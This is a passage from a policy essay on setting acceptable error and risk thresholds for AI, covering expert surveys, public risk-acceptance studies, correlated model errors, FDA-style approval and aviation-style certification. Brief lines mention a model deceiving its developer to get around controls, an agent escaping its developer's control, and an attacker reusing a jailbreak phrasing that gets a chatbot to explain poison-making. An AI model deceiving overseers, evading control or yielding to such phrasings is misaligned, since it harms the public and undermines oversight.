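Current practice is closer to the bottom of this table than the top. The experts also showed their distrust of companies in other answers. They strongly agreed that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold (1.56), that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may downplay risks to stay below them (1.44). They wanted input from academics (1.43) more than from the people most affected (1.04) or the general public (0.66). Some doubted that the public knows enough about the technology to contribute much.

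The experts agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about releasing a model (1.22), but were evenly balanced on a strict rule against releasing one that exceeds the threshold (0.00). They gave similar, moderate support to basing risk thresholds on expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis, and were neutral about using the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving. Private-sector respondents slightly disagreed that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others agreed (0.70).

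These results may overstate support for thresholds, because the survey had no direct question about whether they were a good idea. Some participants in an open consultation, which ran on the OECD.AI website alongside the survey, were sceptical of thresholds. One wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". The consultation is poor evidence of public opinion, because only 45 people took part and at least three of them had also answered the expert survey.

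### Are uncertain numbers better than none?

The best argument for setting a number is that a number is harder to change unnoticed. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to decide afterwards that the risk is acceptable. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and its competitors to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. In May 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for new biological weapons, which it said was to track the danger better. Mowshowitz thinks the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario but is too narrow. A published limit on expected deaths would at least let outsiders see whether such a change allowed more risk.

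A common unit would also help a company spend its safety budget sensibly. Without one, its threshold for cyberattacks might permit a hundred times as many expected deaths as its threshold for biological weapons without anyone knowing. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimating the risks would be enough for this purpose, even if no limit were set.

However, a company that wants a particular answer can probably get it. In the invented example, lowering each of the five estimates by 37% would cut expected deaths to a tenth, and no single change would look obviously unreasonable. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to different assessors, including outsiders, so that nobody can easily manipulate the final estimate. Regulators could also check the estimates. They may know more than companies do about how many groups want to carry out an attack, while companies know more about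 what their models can do, so neither can estimate the overall risk well alone.

Precise numbers can also create false confidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so fast. This is the main reason Koessler and colleagues want companies to rely mostly on capability thresholds for now. They would use risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds, and perhaps to decide when a company must alert its board or a regulator.

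That advice dates from 2024, and capabilities have since become harder to measure. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research required more subjective judgement than it would like. Axios reports that by August the company was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. If evaluators can't tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the threshold loses much of its advantage over an estimate of risk.

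A risk threshold can still be useful when the estimates are poor, if they are far enough from the limit. With a limit of 10 expected deaths, an estimate of 3 to 30 can't settle whether to release a model. An estimate of 300 to 3,000 is just as uncertain, but even its lowest value is 30 times the limit. Publishing the steps behind an estimate would also give critics something specific to dispute. METR was able to object that the evidence didn't support "very low", but with a published chain of estimates it could have identified which one was wrong and calculated how much correcting it changed the result.

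## Asking the public how much risk it accepts

The experts who rated AI thresholds wanted affected people to help set them, but that requires knowing how much risk those people would accept. Researchers have tried to infer this from how people live, asked about it in surveys, and given small groups several days to think it over.

### Inferring acceptance from behaviour

Chauncey Starr, the engineer who later proposed risk limits for nuclear reactors, used national accident records to estimate how much risk society accepts in return for a technology's benefits. In a 1969 article in Science, he assumed that these records reveal society's preferences and that the preferences last long enough to guide later decisions.

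Starr measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure and valued each activity's benefit in dollars. For activities people choose, such as skiing, the benefit was roughly what they spent on it. For those that society largely imposes, such as electric power, it was what the activity added to people's income. He plotted risk against benefit. At the same level of benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. The accepted risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit.

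Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's data and found that the results depended heavily on his assumptions. His curve for involuntary risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position was arbitrary. When they fitted curves to the remaining data, voluntary risk rose with roughly the square of the benefit and involuntary risk with roughly its sixth power. The two curves cross, so the ratio between them is not a constant 1,000.

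The dollar values were just as fragile. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 a person per year, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Under his cube rule, a tenfold difference in benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 10³, or 1,000, which is as large as the gap he claimed to have found between voluntary and involuntary risks. (Starr had attached caveats to his results, and Otway and Cohen were mainly worried about people who cited them without the caveats.)

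The main flaw, which better data wouldn't fix, is that people can live with a risk without consenting to it. They may not know how large it is, or may have no affordable way to avoid it. Starr noted that car travel spread as it became safer, and took this as a sign that society had judged the risk acceptable. But disposable income grew about fourfold while car travel grew about sevenfold, so many people may have started driving because they could now afford a car.

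The same problem arises with AI. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, which by Starr's reasoning would show that they accept its error rate. But OpenAI hasn't published how often it responds badly to people in crisis, so users can't have taken that rate into account. A job applicant whom software wrongly rejects has made no choice at all. Starr's broader idea, that people tolerate more risk when they choose it and have some control over it, is still plausible, but his data can't be used to estimate how much more they tolerate.

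### Asking how many times safer

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people how much risk they would accept in 30 activities and technologies, from vaccination to nuclear power. The respondents were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013.

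Participants first rated either the risks or the benefits of all 30 items. They then judged whether each item's current risk was acceptable, too high, or lower than it needed to be. The instructions defined an acceptable risk as one where further safety would not be worth what it would take to achieve. Anyone who answered "too risky" completed the sentence "To be acceptable, it would have to be ____ times safer".

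| Judgement of the current risk | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Could be riskier | 10% | 8% |
| Acceptable | 40% | 66% |
| Too risky | 50% | 26% |

Some of the activities had become safer by 2013, which may explain part of the change. The samples also differed, since the 1978 participants were an environmentally minded group from one organisation. Neither sample is large or representative enough to show what Americans as a whole would accept.

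The answers about particular activities are harder to interpret. In 2013, respondents who had rated risks gave handguns the highest risk score, but on average they wanted handguns to be only 1.1 times safer and skiing to be 12 times safer. It seems unlikely that many Americans would favour strict rules for ski slopes and none for guns.

Averages like these can hide a lot of disagreement. The researchers used the geometric mean, which limits the effect of extreme answers but doesn't remove it. If 8 of the 33 people in that group had wanted an activity to be 1,000 times safer and the other 25 had been content, the average would have been 1,000^(8/33), or about 5.3 times safer, though nobody gave an answer near that. Participants in 2013 also agreed with one another less than those in 1978. On a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, agreement on how much safer things should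 be fell from 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.3.

The original study found that people accepted somewhat more risk from activities they considered more beneficial, as Starr had claimed, but the replication did not. Both studies found that people's sense of risk depends on more than the number of deaths. People worry more about hazards that are dreaded, catastrophic or poorly understood, and a regulator that looked only at expected deaths would miss this.

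### How safe a driverless car should be

Before anyone had systematically asked the public how safe driverless cars should be, proposals ranged from "as safe as human drivers" to 100 times safer. *Acceptable Risk of Self-Driving Vehicles* cites a view that the stricter proposals lacked a scientific basis.

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, gave 499 people in China scenarios with different levels of traffic risk and asked whether each was acceptable, rather than asking directly how many times safer driverless cars should be. They compared the answers for driverless cars with those for human drivers and calculated that a driverless car had to be four to five times as safe for the same share of people to accept it.

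An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose acceptance falls by 20 percentage points every time the risk rises tenfold, and at any given risk, 13 points fewer people accept a driverless car than a human driver. To make up those 13 points, the driverless car has to be safer by a factor of:

10^(13 ÷ 20) ≈ 4.5

A gap of 8 points would give a factor of 2.5, and a gap of 18 points would give 7.9. A fairly small change in how people answer can therefore greatly change the standard.

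The study also found that half of the respondents hoped for a traffic risk about 100 times lower than today's, a much stricter figure. Liu and colleagues treated the less strict figure as the limit of what people would tolerate and the stricter one as what they would broadly accept, much as British safety regulators distinguish tolerable from broadly acceptable risk. A politician could truthfully cite either figure as what the public wants.

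ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride* converts the lower standard into about three to five deaths per 100,000 people a year, compared with a global rate of 17.4. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe by that measure, so they would meet the standard if it applied to injuries. They haven't yet driven enough miles to show whether they meet it for deaths.

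Later studies in China and South Korea again found that people wanted driverless cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. When researchers described a driverless car and a human driver as equally safe, participants still accepted less risk from the car, apparently because they trusted it less.

Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan offered another explanation in *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), based on three studies with 4,566 participants. Most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is slightly safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves. Participants also distrusted algorithms in general, and the researchers found both attitudes hard to change.

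Some of these drivers may be right that they are safer than average, though, because drunk and distracted drivers raise the average crash rate. Overconfidence also explains only why people wouldn't hand over the wheel themselves, not how much risk they would accept from other people's self-driving cars when crossing the road.

If a regulator required self-driving cars to be at least four times as safe as human drivers, it would ban a car that was three times as safe. In a country with 40,000 road deaths a year where such cars could take over a tenth of the driving, the ban would lead to about 2,700 more deaths a year. Many people who wouldn't ride in the car might still not want a ban with that result, but the surveys didn't include that question.

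### Medicine and superhuman AI

People seem to want AI to make fewer mistakes than doctors, too, though perhaps by a smaller margin. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold et al., 2023) reports a survey of radiology department staff at a Danish hospital, conducted after software for detecting knee arthritis had misclassified its first patient. On average, the staff would accept an error rate of 6.8% from AI and 11.3% from people. They were professionals judging a low-risk use, so patients might well answer differently.

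Polls about catastrophic risk rarely ask what probability of catastrophe people would accept. In a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This is good evidence that people want more caution. But testing cannot prove that a risk is zero, so someone would still have to decide what counts as proof.

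### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury gives a small, roughly representative group time to question experts and discuss a problem before voting. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, helped organise two British juries of 18 people. Each jury spent five days considering whether an AI system's accuracy matters more than its ability to explain its decisions. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) describe the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*.

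The jurors chose between three hypothetical systems. The first explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. The second gave a partial explanation and was about as accurate as an expert. The third was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation. The jurors voted separately on four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which offenders could enter a rehabilitation programme instead of facing a charge.

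The jurors favoured accuracy in the stroke and kidney cases. A stroke patient, for example, mainly needs the right treatment quickly. In the recruitment and criminal justice cases, they gave explanations at least as much weight as accuracy. They reasoned that a rejected applicant or an offender could learn from an explanation, and that people could use explanations to spot bias.

The jurors were in effect willing to accept more errors in criminal justice if people could see how the system had reached its decision. Researchers would not have learned this from a survey about tolerable error rates alone. The jurors' preference suggests that an acceptable error rate should depend partly on whether someone can discover a mistake and get it corrected.

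Thirty-six jurors are too few to establish what Britain thinks, and the organisers had fixed the options in advance. If a developer can build a system that is both accurate and explainable, nobody has to choose between the two. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kind of error is more common. Jurors might have voted differently if the less accurate system had mostly sent people to rehabilitation who should have been charged, rather than charging people who should have gone to rehabilitation.

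### Public input on the most capable models

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought experts together at the AI Action Summit in Paris to discuss thresholds for advanced AI. Choi and Rogers (2025) summarise the discussion in *Insights from the AI Action Summit*. Participants agreed that thresholds involve value judgements, and that expressing a limit as a probability can hide those judgements. They wanted governments, developers, academics, civil society and the public to be continuously involved in setting thresholds.

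The summary doesn't explain how the public would take part or what would happen if it disagreed with the experts. The participants it lists came from AI companies, the nuclear and aviation industries, specialist organisations and the EU's AI Office. Ziosi and colleagues note that many risk management frameworks recommend involving affected people, but that systematic methods for doing so are still limited or underused.

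International commitments are less demanding. At the 2024 Seoul summit, leading AI companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk "with input from trusted actors", according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. That wording doesn't require them to consult the public.

In June 2023 the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran a public exercise on AI risk, called an Alignment Assembly, and OpenAI committed to hearing the results. Participants repeatedly chose between two statements about what AI safety should involve, and could add their own, according to Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* reports that participants cared more about good governance than about specific risks, and worried about relying too much on technology nobody understands.

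This was closer to a survey than to a jury, and it covered which risks matter, not how much of any risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) later gave OpenAI's safety framework a score of 0% for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk, and found no evidence that the company had consulted either.

### The case for asking

Choosing an acceptable error rate involves values as well as facts, and engineers have no special authority over values. Starr illustrated this by asking whether it is worse for one person to be disabled for a year or for 365 people to be disabled for a day each. The total number of days is the same, so measurement cannot answer the question. According to Khlaaf and West's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Starr thought that a technologist's job in a democracy ends with measuring the risk.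 Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have gone beyond that role by deciding how much risk everyone else must bear.

They overstate the public's past role when they write that the United States largely set its safety thresholds through broad democratic deliberation. The public had little influence on the nuclear regulator's 0.1% limit, and apparently none on the one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft. Still, AI companies shouldn't consult people poorly just because earlier regulators did.

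A second argument is that people who bear a risk should have a say in it. The argument is strongest where they can't refuse the risk, as with pedestrians near driverless cars or passers-by filmed by police cameras. Patients at the hearing on natalizumab could at least decline the drug. But the people at risk are often a small part of the public, so consulting the public as a whole doesn't guarantee that anyone hears them.

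### Objections

People's answers, including experts', depend on how the question is worded. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When the same programme was described as leaving 400 people to die, only 22% chose it. A regulator that commissions a survey could therefore get the answer it wants by choosing the wording. It can reduce this problem by testing several wordings and publishing all the results. If the answers vary widely, it shouldn't base a limit on any one of them.

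Small probabilities are also a difficulty, because few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Counts are easier to think about. Most people can form a view on whether catching one more wanted person is worth wrongly flagging nearly 60 others, as in the earlier example of police cameras. Counts help less with catastrophic risks, where the probabilities are tiny and experts disagree about them.

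The most serious objection is that a majority may accept a risk that falls on other people. At the lowest match threshold tested for police cameras, the estimated false alert rate was more than ten times as high for Black women as for White women, so White voters could choose that setting at little risk to themselves. A small jury might not include the people most affected. Black people make up about 4% of the population of England and Wales, so 18 people picked at random would include no Black person about 48% of the time (0.96¹⁸). Organisers can reserve places for affected groups, but those jurors could still lose the vote. A law setting a maximum error rate for every group before anyone votes would protect them better.

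Officials may also ignore the result, or ask too narrow a question, as when the American workplace regulator asked only whether its benzene limit was feasible. The 2019 juries had more influence, since the ICO drew on them for its guidance on explaining AI decisions. It helps if the deciding body commits in advance to answering the recommendations publicly and giving reasons for any it rejects.

### Using the methods in a real decision

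A jury seems the best way to examine the central trade-off in a decision such as the police match threshold. Jurors could see how many wanted people and how many innocent people each setting would flag, broken down by ethnic group, and hear from crime victims and people the police had wrongly stopped. They could recommend different limits for murder suspects and shoplifters. Ministers or Parliament would still make the decision, because 18 jurors have no mandate to set policy for everyone else.

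A survey could then test whether the wider public shares the jurors' priorities, and whether the groups that bear most of the errors disagree with everyone else. Asking people to choose between realistic settings would be more useful than asking them for a tolerable error rate, because they would have to accept the consequences of their choice.

Behaviour is most informative once a system is in use, but only if people know the error rate and can easily refuse. If a clinic told patients how many melanomas its skin cancer software misses and offered them a dermatologist instead, with no longer wait, the share who chose the software would be some evidence of whether patients accept its errors. Walking past a police camera doesn't show that someone accepts its errors, because avoiding the street may mean missing work.

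For catastrophic risk, the public could help most by judging how severity should affect the limit. A jury could consider whether an enormous disaster is worse than a smaller, likelier one with the same expected deaths, and how much benefit would justify either risk. Experts would have to estimate whether a particular model stays within the limit, and jurors would need to know how uncertain those estimates are before choosing the limit.

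## Whether the older rules can be carried over to AI

Government agencies usually decide how much risk is acceptable from reactors, food, medicines and aircraft, while AI companies mostly decide for themselves. Behrens and Özcan draw this contrast in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* and want AI regulation to borrow from the older industries. They slightly overstate how much those industries rely on fixed limits, since the American nuclear regulator doesn't license reactors by its numerical goals and the FDA has no maximum rate of side effects. They also concede that no other sector shares all the key features of advanced AI. An older rule can therefore work for AI only where the AI system has the features the rule depends on.

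### Eight conditions

A limit on errors is easiest to set and enforce when the eight conditions in the first column are met. In the last column, "agent" means an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, with access to computers, accounts or money.

| Condition | Autonomous eye test | Driverless car | General chatbot | Highly capable agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can count the harm | Yes | Yes | For some questions | For routine mistakes |
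| They know what to count it against | Patients | Miles, if the company publishes them | Messages, conversations or users | No common unit |
| The product stays the same | Between authorised versions | No | No | No |
| It has a defined use | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Failures are independent | No | No | No | No |
| Nobody is trying to make it fail | Mostly | Mostly | No | No |
| There is a human or historical baseline | Yes, but studies disagree | Yes | For some tasks | Not for catastrophes |
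| Failures come to light after sale | Few missed cases do | Crashes do | Rarely | Rarely |

The eye test meets most of the conditions. It has one job, and patients have no reason to trick it. Its main weakness is that few of its misses are discovered.

Driverless car crashes can be counted and compared with those of human drivers, but the cars' software keeps changing. Natalizumab is the same antibody it was in 2004, so each new case of the brain infection linked to it improved the estimate of its risk. Waymo's crash record combines many versions of its software, and the next version could be worse than all of them.

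A chatbot has no defined use, and some people try to make it fail. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison. A test with random phrasings would find a failure rate of 0.01%, but someone who knows that phrasing can use it every time and post it online. Aviation's limit of one in a billion applies to parts that fail by chance, so it doesn't account for people who search for a weakness.

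Even choosing the denominator for an AI agent's error rate is difficult. A low error rate per step can become a high rate per task, just as a chatbot's low rate per message can become a high rate per conversation. An agent's tasks may run from ten steps to thousands. Human workers provide a baseline for routine jobs, but there is no record of how often people do what an agent might do if it escaped its developer's control.

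Reporting is probably the easiest condition for a legislature to fix. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, as described in *Congress moves at tech pace*, has four triggers for a "critical safety incident", and three of them don't require harm. One of those three is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Regulators could learn from such near misses before anyone is injured.

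Even a system that meets all eight conditions may not suit this kind of rule. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, argues that risk regulation typically assumes people will use a technology and tries to fix its problems. It works best on harms that are easy to count, can make policy choices look like technical ones, and usually doesn't compensate the injured. For example, a limit on false alerts from police cameras doesn't settle whether police should scan crowds at all, and it doesn't compensate people whom officers wrongly stop.

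### When every copy makes the same mistake

Failures are not independent in any of the four systems. Suppose 1,000 doctors see 100 patients each and misdiagnose 1% of them. They make mistakes on different kinds of patients, because one doctor is tired and another has forgotten a rare disease. If all 1,000 rely on one AI model with the same error rate, its errors could all be the same mistake, repeated on every patient with one unusual form of a disease.

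| | 1,000 independent doctors | One model used by all |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among 100,000 patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of those 1,000 patients, how many get a wrong second opinion | 10 | 1,000 |
| Extra errors if one doctor, or the model, goes from 1% to 5% | 4 | 4,000 |

One advantage of shared errors is that once someone finds the model's mistake, the company may be able to correct it everywhere with an update, while retraining 1,000 doctors could take years.

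Doctors aren't fully independent either, since they learn from the same textbooks and find the same cases hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) makes the related point that whether AI models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares.

Using models from different companies should make failures more independent, but perhaps not by much. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of that gap is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. It is more worrying that the most similar errors tended to come from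 the more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together exactly. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction.

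Correlation also weakens any safeguard in which one copy of a model checks another. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), errors of agents running the same model had an average correlation of 0.679. By the standard formula, ten such agents are worth:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.679) ≈ 1.4 independent forecasters

When hiring models make correlated errors, every employer can wrongly reject the same applicant. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have had no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. Many of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, and 20 perfectly accurate employers would all have rejected the same 75%. But anyone the models wrongly rejected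 would have had few other places to apply.

An individual employer has little reason to prevent this. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, noisier judgements would. A regulator could limit errors within groups of similar cases as well as on average, and perhaps limit how many decisions may depend on one model. There is a precedent in aviation, where manufacturers have to study faults that could disable several systems at once.

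### An FDA for algorithms

*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed a new federal agency whose approval developers would need before selling certain complex and dangerous algorithms. The developer would have to show that its product was safe and effective for its intended use. The agency could attach conditions, such as allowing a self-driving system only on highways, and penalise other uses. Most software would be exempt.

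Tutt wanted a single agency because the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a plane, and separate regulators could treat it inconsistently. He also thought courts would be too slow, since it is hard to trace a harm to an algorithm and then to a responsible person. His main evidence was the FDA's history. In 1937 an American company sold an untested medicine made with a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress gave the FDA power to review drugs before they were sold. Tutt hoped Congress would act on algorithms without waiting for a similar disaster.

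His sample standards show how hard this model would be to apply. A self-driving car would have to be shown, with 95% confidence, to have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. As in RAND's calculation, that would take about 265 million miles without a fatal accident, and no company could drive that far on public roads before it had permission to use them. The agency would have to let a few cars on the road first and allow more as the evidence grew, much as Utah planned to do with prescription renewals.

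Tutt's standard for hiring software is easier to test. The software could not underrepresent any protected group among its favoured applicants by more than 20%. If the software shortlisted 30% of men, it would have to shortlist at least 24% of women. But the standard leaves out most errors, so a program that picked names at random would pass.

Later reports disagreed about what such an agency should approve. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), based on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, recommended approval before sale for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. It said that high-risk uses might need a second approval. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) took no position on whether to create an agency. It found that the FDA's approach carries over best to particular applications, and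 that it might be impossible to identify all potential harms of foundation models in advance.

Both institutes have a point. If regulators check only finished products, a flaw in one foundation model may spread to thousands of them before anyone finds it. But testers can't measure a model's error rate without knowing what people will use it for. One answer is to test foundation models for a few foreseeable dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and to set acceptable error rates for each application. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests starting with light approval requirements and strong transparency, so that regulators learn enough to make the approval requirements stricter.

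The AI Now Institute also points out that drug regulation makes companies prove their products work, which AI policy often leaves out. This matters for error rates because patients had reason to accept natalizumab's risk only if the drug prevented relapses. Likewise, hiring software that chooses no better than chance has no benefit to justify its mistakes.

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) applied something like the test used for drugs to the most capable models. It defined risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensured that a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The FDA could compare relapses prevented with infections caused in the same group of patients. But a general-purpose model's benefits range from faster programming to new medicines, nobody has a reliable figure for its catastrophic risk, and many of the people at risk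 may never use it.

### Delay and capture

Critics expect an approval requirement to slow progress. In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson call licensing a recipe for technological stagnation. The FDA's record gives them some support. IDx spent eight years in talks with the FDA before it could begin its eye-test trial, and the Ada Lovelace Institute reports that a multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favours large companies. The institute suggests lighter requirements for small developers with few users.

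Tutt answers those who think it is too soon to regulate by arguing that algorithms develop so fast that "too soon" could quickly become "too late". That is a good reason to start building an agency, but it doesn't make approvals faster. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends that governments seriously consider approval rules for the most capable models, but that they do a good deal of groundwork before applying them. A long review is also harder to justify for a chatbot that its maker will replace within months than for a drug that patients may take for decades.

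The other common worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that companies' fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates the fees with industry every five years and reports back on how it spends them. Staff also move between the agency and industry. Scott Gottlieb, for example, joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the FDA.

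Tutt accepts that a powerful central agency could be captured, but thinks the alternative is more likely to be incoherence and inaction. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants mandatory industry fees to fund an AI regulator too. That seems workable if the law sets the fees and companies have no say in how the regulator spends them. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would address another route to capture by having Congress's audit office report each year on whether AI auditors remain independent.

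The United States has been approving some releases informally. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reports that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and got permission for a broad release in July 2026. In June, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, citing an undisclosed security concern. Anthropic had to disable both models because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) that objects to the lack of transparency. Without a published standard, a company can't tell what it has to fix, and the public doesn't know what risk the government has accepted.

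Pressure for a formal system has grown since. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. In October, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for FDA-style approval, according to *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026).

### A certificate for one failure in a billion

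Aviation is the other model reformers often want to copy. Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage certificate in *Bounding the Black Box*. First, a public authority sets the highest tolerable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which it applies. Then a statistical test determines, without access to the system's inner workings, whether the system stays within that limit.

Their example is a car's emergency braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians. The test works roughly as follows:

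1. The developer samples images in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian.
2. It makes many randomly disturbed copies of each image, adding glare, lens scratches or electronic noise, and records how confident the system is in its best wrong answer.
3. If those confidence scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical adjustment, the curve gives the probability that a disturbance would make the wrong answer win.
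4. The developer averages these probabilities over all the images and adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample's average is likely to be from the true one.

The system passes if the result is no higher than the authority's limit. Levy and Perl adopt aviation's limit of one in a billion per operating hour and discuss certifying it at 99% confidence. They write that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they don't give the result. Even if the average failure probability in the sample were zero, the margin alone would have to be no more than one in a billion:

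√(ln 100 ÷ 2n) ≤ 10⁻⁹, which gives n ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

At a million images a second, that would take about 73,000 years. Hoeffding's inequality needs so many because it makes no use of the fact that the failures are rare. A simple pass-or-fail test with no failures needs far fewer, by the calculation behind the rule of three:

(1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ = 0.01, which gives n ≈ 4.6 billion

| Tolerable failure rate, at 99% confidence | Samples needed with Hoeffding's inequality | Samples needed without a failure |
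|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 23,000 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 million | 4,603 |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 4.6 billion |

At the same speed, a computer could process 4.6 billion images in a little over an hour, but somebody would have to collect them. The images would need to be independent examples of what the car will encounter, so a billion altered copies of one street scene wouldn't count.

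A developer needs only a few thousand copies to draw the bell curve in the third step, but a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the curve's centre, where none of those copies would fall. The developer would be assuming that the curve keeps its shape there. In one test on a language model, the method estimated robustness at 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That gap of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for most purposes, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a one-in-a-billion limit.

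The units don't match either, because the limit is per operating hour and the test gives a probability per disturbed image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If every misread image caused a failure, a rate of one in a billion images would mean a failure about every 9,300 hours. In practice one misread image rarely matters, because the next may be correct, so the developer needs a model of how errors in a series of images lead to a crash. Levy and Perl propose weighting each type of disturbance by how often drivers encounter it, but those weights would be estimates too.

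A more basic gap is that the test starts with images the system already gets right. A system that missed 2% of pedestrians in perfect conditions could still earn a certificate, because the test would leave those images out. The certificate covers only how often random disturbance makes a correct answer wrong, which is one source of error among several.

Levy and Perl acknowledge several other limits. Their method excludes deliberate attacks and situations unlike those in the test, so it would not cover someone altering a road sign to fool the camera, or unfamiliar layouts of traffic cones like those that may have confused Waymo's cars. It also doesn't assess fairness. The bell curve often fails to fit when the test adds typing errors to a language model's input. They present the braking example as a proof of concept and say that a full validation would require certifying a real deployed system.

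### What carries over

Levy and Perl's proposal is most useful where it separates choosing the limit from measuring against it. They insist that nobody can derive the tolerable failure rate from engineering, that the developer must not choose it, and that the authority must publish it before testing begins so that affected people can challenge it. The EU AI Act leaves that choice to the provider. The separation would work with a different statistical test and a much less strict limit. If an authority decided that diagnostic software may miss at most 1 in 100 cases of a disease, testing the software on 459 confirmed cases without a miss would show with 99% confidence that it meets the limit. A larger trial could allow for a few misses.

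Aviation's number doesn't carry over to a camera or a chatbot, because it came from the accident record of older aircraft and a convenient guess about how many ways an aircraft can fail. For software, aviation requires developers to trace each requirement through the code and its tests, with stricter checks for more dangerous functions, rather than relying on testing to show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so no lines of code correspond to "brake for pedestrians". Researchers have checked small networks exactly, including one for avoiding aircraft collisions with about 300 artificial neurons, but Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand.

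Drug regulators' practice of approving a product for a stated use carries over well to diagnostic software and partly to driverless cars, provided that a significant update triggers a new test. Levy and Perl would also require retesting after such an update, and automating the test would make it cheaper. A chatbot could be approved for particular uses, such as answering questions about voting, but not for everything people might ask.

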